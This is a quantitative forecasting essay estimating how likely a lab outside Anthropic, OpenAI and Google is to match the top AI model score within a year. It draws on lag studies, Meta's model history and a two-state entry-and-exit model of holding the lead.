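The two methods give different answers when progress speeds up. If a forecaster ignores Moonshot's later work and the change of method, the gap between Kimi K3's 157.33 and Fable 5.2's 174 is 16.7 points, or 14 months at the old rate. But a leader first passed Kimi K3's score in March, eight months before Fable 5.2 came out. Dividing by the old rate overstates the lag because the top score rose 11.5 points in the five months between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, a rate of about 28 points a year.

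Two records chosen after the fact are weak evidence of a lasting acceleration. Epoch AI's trend line predicted about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% range up to 174, so Fable 5.2 was at the edge of that range. If 28 points a year turns out to be the new rate, the gap for a lab that stays exactly four months behind will grow from under five points to over nine, and critics will say the lab is falling back even though its lag hasn't changed. It is therefore safer to measure the lag by looking up when a leader first reached the follower's score than to calculate it from a fixed rate.

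### How far behind the followers usually are

Most studies of lag compare open-weight models with closed ones, which customers can use but not download. This comparison is useful for the forecast because several of the strongest candidates for fourth lab are Chinese companies that publish their weights. It is an imperfect fit, though, because xAI and Meta now sell closed models.

In October 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of three months, or about 7 ECI points, since January 2023. Its second study covered 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the overall leader was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months and the gap averaged 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points.

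At 14 points a year, gaining eight points takes nearly seven months, which doesn't fit a lag of four months. The four-month figure comes from Epoch AI's lenient rule for catching up. Under its stricter rule, the lag was six months. The stricter rule is the relevant one for forecasting parity, because parity here means a score at least as high.

The lag also depends on whether developers can see the test questions. Across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models in 2026 trailed closed models by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten months on private ones. The lag is the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open-weight model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of these scores in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 passed them 4.3 months later. The lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

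Part of the difference between scores on public and private tests probably comes from developers tuning their models for well-known benchmarks. Another part may come from how the private tests are run. To keep the questions private, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse than the original.

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, gave a more optimistic estimate, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. It used METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete to estimate that open models lagged closed ones by 4.4 months in September 2026. It also found that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months.

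That extrapolation deserves little weight. Small errors in either doubling time would change the date greatly, and the growing lag on private tests suggests the opposite trend. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy.

The chance of parity depends on how often a lab makes a jump large enough to erase its lag. Even a reliable figure for the average lag wouldn't give that chance, since a lab that is always four months behind never catches up. Meta is an example of how much one lab's lag can vary.

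### Meta's fall and return

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with OpenAI and Google for two weeks in the summer of 2024. In the September 2026 figures it scores 128.97, just above GPT-4o's 128.80 but a point below Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After releasing it, Meta released nothing better for more than eight months, while OpenAI introduced reasoning models.

Llama 4 Maverick, the model with the inflated Arena rating, followed in April 2025 at 133.03. Ten days later OpenAI released o3, at 147.06. So Meta had gone from parity to 14 points behind in nine months. Maverick was four points better than Llama 3.1, but the leaders had gained 17 points.

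Meta's next scored model after Maverick, Muse Spark, came out a year later, on 8 April 2026. By then Meta was almost 19 months behind, measured from when a leader first reached Maverick's score. Muse Spark cut that gap to under five months.

Whether this returned Meta to near parity depends on when the forecaster looked. All of these scores are for the same two models, neither of which OpenAI or Meta had to change for the gap to move:

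| ECI snapshot | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May 2026 | 155.11 | 156.13 | 1.0 |
| July 2026 | 154.57 | 156.22 | 1.7 |
| September 2026 | 152.56 | 156.49 | 3.9 |

OpenAI also had a stronger public model than GPT-5.4. The more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro scores 158.55 in the September figures, six points above Muse Spark. Meta's two updates that summer added 2.6 points, but the leaders gained more, and by mid-August Meta was 7.3 points behind.

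Meta's history is a reason not to rule out a lab just because its last model was poor. Money and staff can produce a large jump after a quiet year, but that jump may not be enough to reach the top. Muse Spark improved on Maverick by almost 20 points and still fell short.

### A two-state model

The earlier calculation of closing-date odds used invented rates for drawing level and for falling behind again. The record is now long enough to estimate both. A lab is at the top if its best public model scores at least as high as every other lab's, and behind otherwise.

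The table below covers 1 January 2024 to 13 August 2026 and uses the September figures. It leaves out OpenAI, which was leading at the start of the period.

| Developer | Times it reached the top | Days at the top | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | 185 | 25 |
| Google | 2 | 39 | 30 |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Mistral and Amazon | 0 | 0 | 220 in total |

Anthropic's first spell, with Claude 3 Opus, counts here only because the September figures omit the February 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Anthropic's third spell, with Claude Fable 5, was still running in mid-August.

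Anthropic and Google spent a combined 224 days in the top spot and lost it four times, so they fell behind at a rate of 0.54 times a month. The average stay was therefore about eight weeks, and a lab at the top had roughly a 42% chance of losing its place within a month. The earlier example assumed that parity lasts four months, which was too long.

Among individual models, GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days, but Epoch AI found that later leaders stayed in front for a median of about seven weeks. The next-longest lead, by o1, lasted 98 days. Counting leads by company instead of by model favors OpenAI over its rivals, because in the September figures eight of the 17 changes of leader after GPT-4 were one OpenAI model overtaking another.

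The rate of reaching the top is harder to estimate. Anthropic got there about once for every eight months it spent behind, and Google once for every 15. Pooling all nine developers gives five entries in 275 lab-months, or one every 55. If seven labs were trying to become the fourth at the top, that rate would mean a 78% chance that at least one succeeds within a year.

Pooling assumes that the labs are alike, but the table shows that they aren't. If the seven labs that never reached the top had shared the average rate, we would expect about four successes among them, and the chance of none would be 2%. Anthropic and Google are evidently better at reaching the top than the others, perhaps because their earlier success brings in money and staff.

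A forecaster should therefore estimate the fourth labs' rate from the fourth labs alone. They have no entries in the 35 months since January 2024, as the autumn's top scores also went to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. With no past events, the time-invariant rule from the GPT-4 forecast gives

12/(35 + 12) = 26%

for at least one entry in the next twelve months. The matching monthly rate is 1/35, or 0.029. By the earlier formula, the long-run share of days on which some fourth lab is at the top is 0.029/(0.029 + 0.54), or 5%.

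So a fourth lab is about five times as likely to reach parity at some point in the year (26%) as to have it on a date chosen in advance (5%). The 26% is more relevant to whether another company can build a leading model, while the 5% is more useful to a customer who wants the best model on the day they sign a contract.

### Where 70% comes from, and how it did in 2026

A forecaster at the end of 2025 would probably have counted entries by third labs instead. The obvious count is three in the 24 months of 2024 and 2025: Anthropic, Meta and xAI. If the exponent in the time-invariant formula is the number of past entries, the chance of another within twelve months is

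1 − (1 + 12/24)^(−3) = 70%

Both the count and the exponent are wrong. The closing dates fixed this period in advance, so the exponent should be the number of entries plus one, and three entries would give 80%.

But xAI's Grok 4 fell just short of o3-pro, and even its standing against the ordinary o3 depends on the snapshot. Grok 4 was 0.16 points ahead in May 2026, equal in July and 0.15 behind in September. The two errors cancel, because with only Anthropic and Meta on the list, the exponent is again three and the answer is again 70%.

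The forecast then did badly. No new third lab matched OpenAI and Google between January and mid-August 2026, and the closest, xAI's Grok 4.20 in February, was 4.1 points short. If the year ends that way, the 70% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.49. The score would be 0.09 if a second success by Anthropic counted, since Claude Fable 5 passed OpenAI's best model in June. But that lead is uncertain, because Fable 5 was 0.3 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro in the July snapshot and 0.8 ahead in the September one.

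One miss on a 70% forecast is unsurprising, but the dates of the entries suggest a more serious problem, which is that the rate of entry was not constant. Anthropic and Meta first reached parity within five weeks of each other in the summer of 2024, and no other lab did so in the following 28 months. If entries came at a constant rate, the chance that both would fall so early in the 35-month record is about 4%. The labs that matched GPT-4o did so when the leader was barely improving. The most likely reason for the slowdown in entries is that OpenAI's reasoning models more than doubled the pace of improvement at the front, from 6 points a year to 14.

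Adding Anthropic to the leaders lowers the count of entries further, to zero, because Llama 3.1 405B was one point behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet and so didn't match all three. That gap is well within the margin of error, however. If Llama counted as a match, the chance of a new entry within twelve months would be 45% instead of 26%.

### What could change the rate

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, lets a follower skip some of the work of discovering what good answers look like. People disagree about how much of the Chinese labs' progress depends on it. The dispute matters less for this forecast than it seems to, because a lab can't learn from a leader's model until that model is released. Distillation can therefore shorten a lag, but it offers no obvious way to take the lead. The leaders could lengthen the lag by restricting access to their models, but this would change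 almost nothing if distillation accounts for little of the progress.

Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max scored zero on the tax test, which is only weak evidence that copied ability is narrow. Heavy tuning for popular benchmarks or a lack of training on American tax forms would explain the scores equally well.

Leading labs' total spending on computing power has risen sharply. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. It had spent $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, so a contender that doubles its budget every year falls further behind. Chinese labs also have trouble getting chips. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's large data center in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

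Capacity doesn't guarantee a lead, though. Artificial Analysis now lists SpaceXAI as Grok's developer, so that lab presumably has better access to Colossus 2 than anyone. Yet Grok 4.6 scored below models from Moonshot and Alibaba. Inflection's 22,000 chips, which cost far less, didn't give it a lead in 2023 either.

Some of the leaders' strongest models are not on general sale. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, and that the model found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in Firefox during testing. Such models don't count under the rules, which makes parity easier to reach than if they did. Epoch AI gives unreleased models as one reason its estimate of the lag may be too short.

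When labs hold better models back, parity probably also ends sooner. If a fourth lab took first place, a leader with a better model in reserve could release it within weeks. Holding models back should therefore raise both the rate of reaching the top and the rate of losing it, so it might hardly change the forecast for a single closing date.

### A forecast for the next twelve months

The 26% estimate accounts for the fact that no fourth lab has reached the top, but not for how close any came. The nearest miss was 1.0 points in 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B), 0.6 in 2025 (Grok 4), and 4.1 in 2026 up to mid-August.

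The other releases of 2026 were no closer. In that period, Moonshot, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta released 16 models that each beat its lab's previous best. On release day, those models were 7.5 points behind the leader on average, and most were five to nine points behind. A release that matched the leader would have been far outside this range.

Suppose misses this wide are half as likely before a year with an entry as before a year without one. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5, which lowers the chance of an entry from 26% to 15% and the chance of being level on the final day from 5% to about 2%. Both results depend on the assumed ratio, and a forecaster who thought the misses were uninformative would stay at 26% and 5%.

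There are good reasons not to go much below 15%. Five well-funded labs are now close together, so any of them could make the jump, and Meta gained almost 20 points with one release. The leaders could also stall, as OpenAI did after GPT-4. Or a fourth lab could be the first to find the next improvement as large as reasoning models, in which case its earlier lag would be of little use in forecasting.
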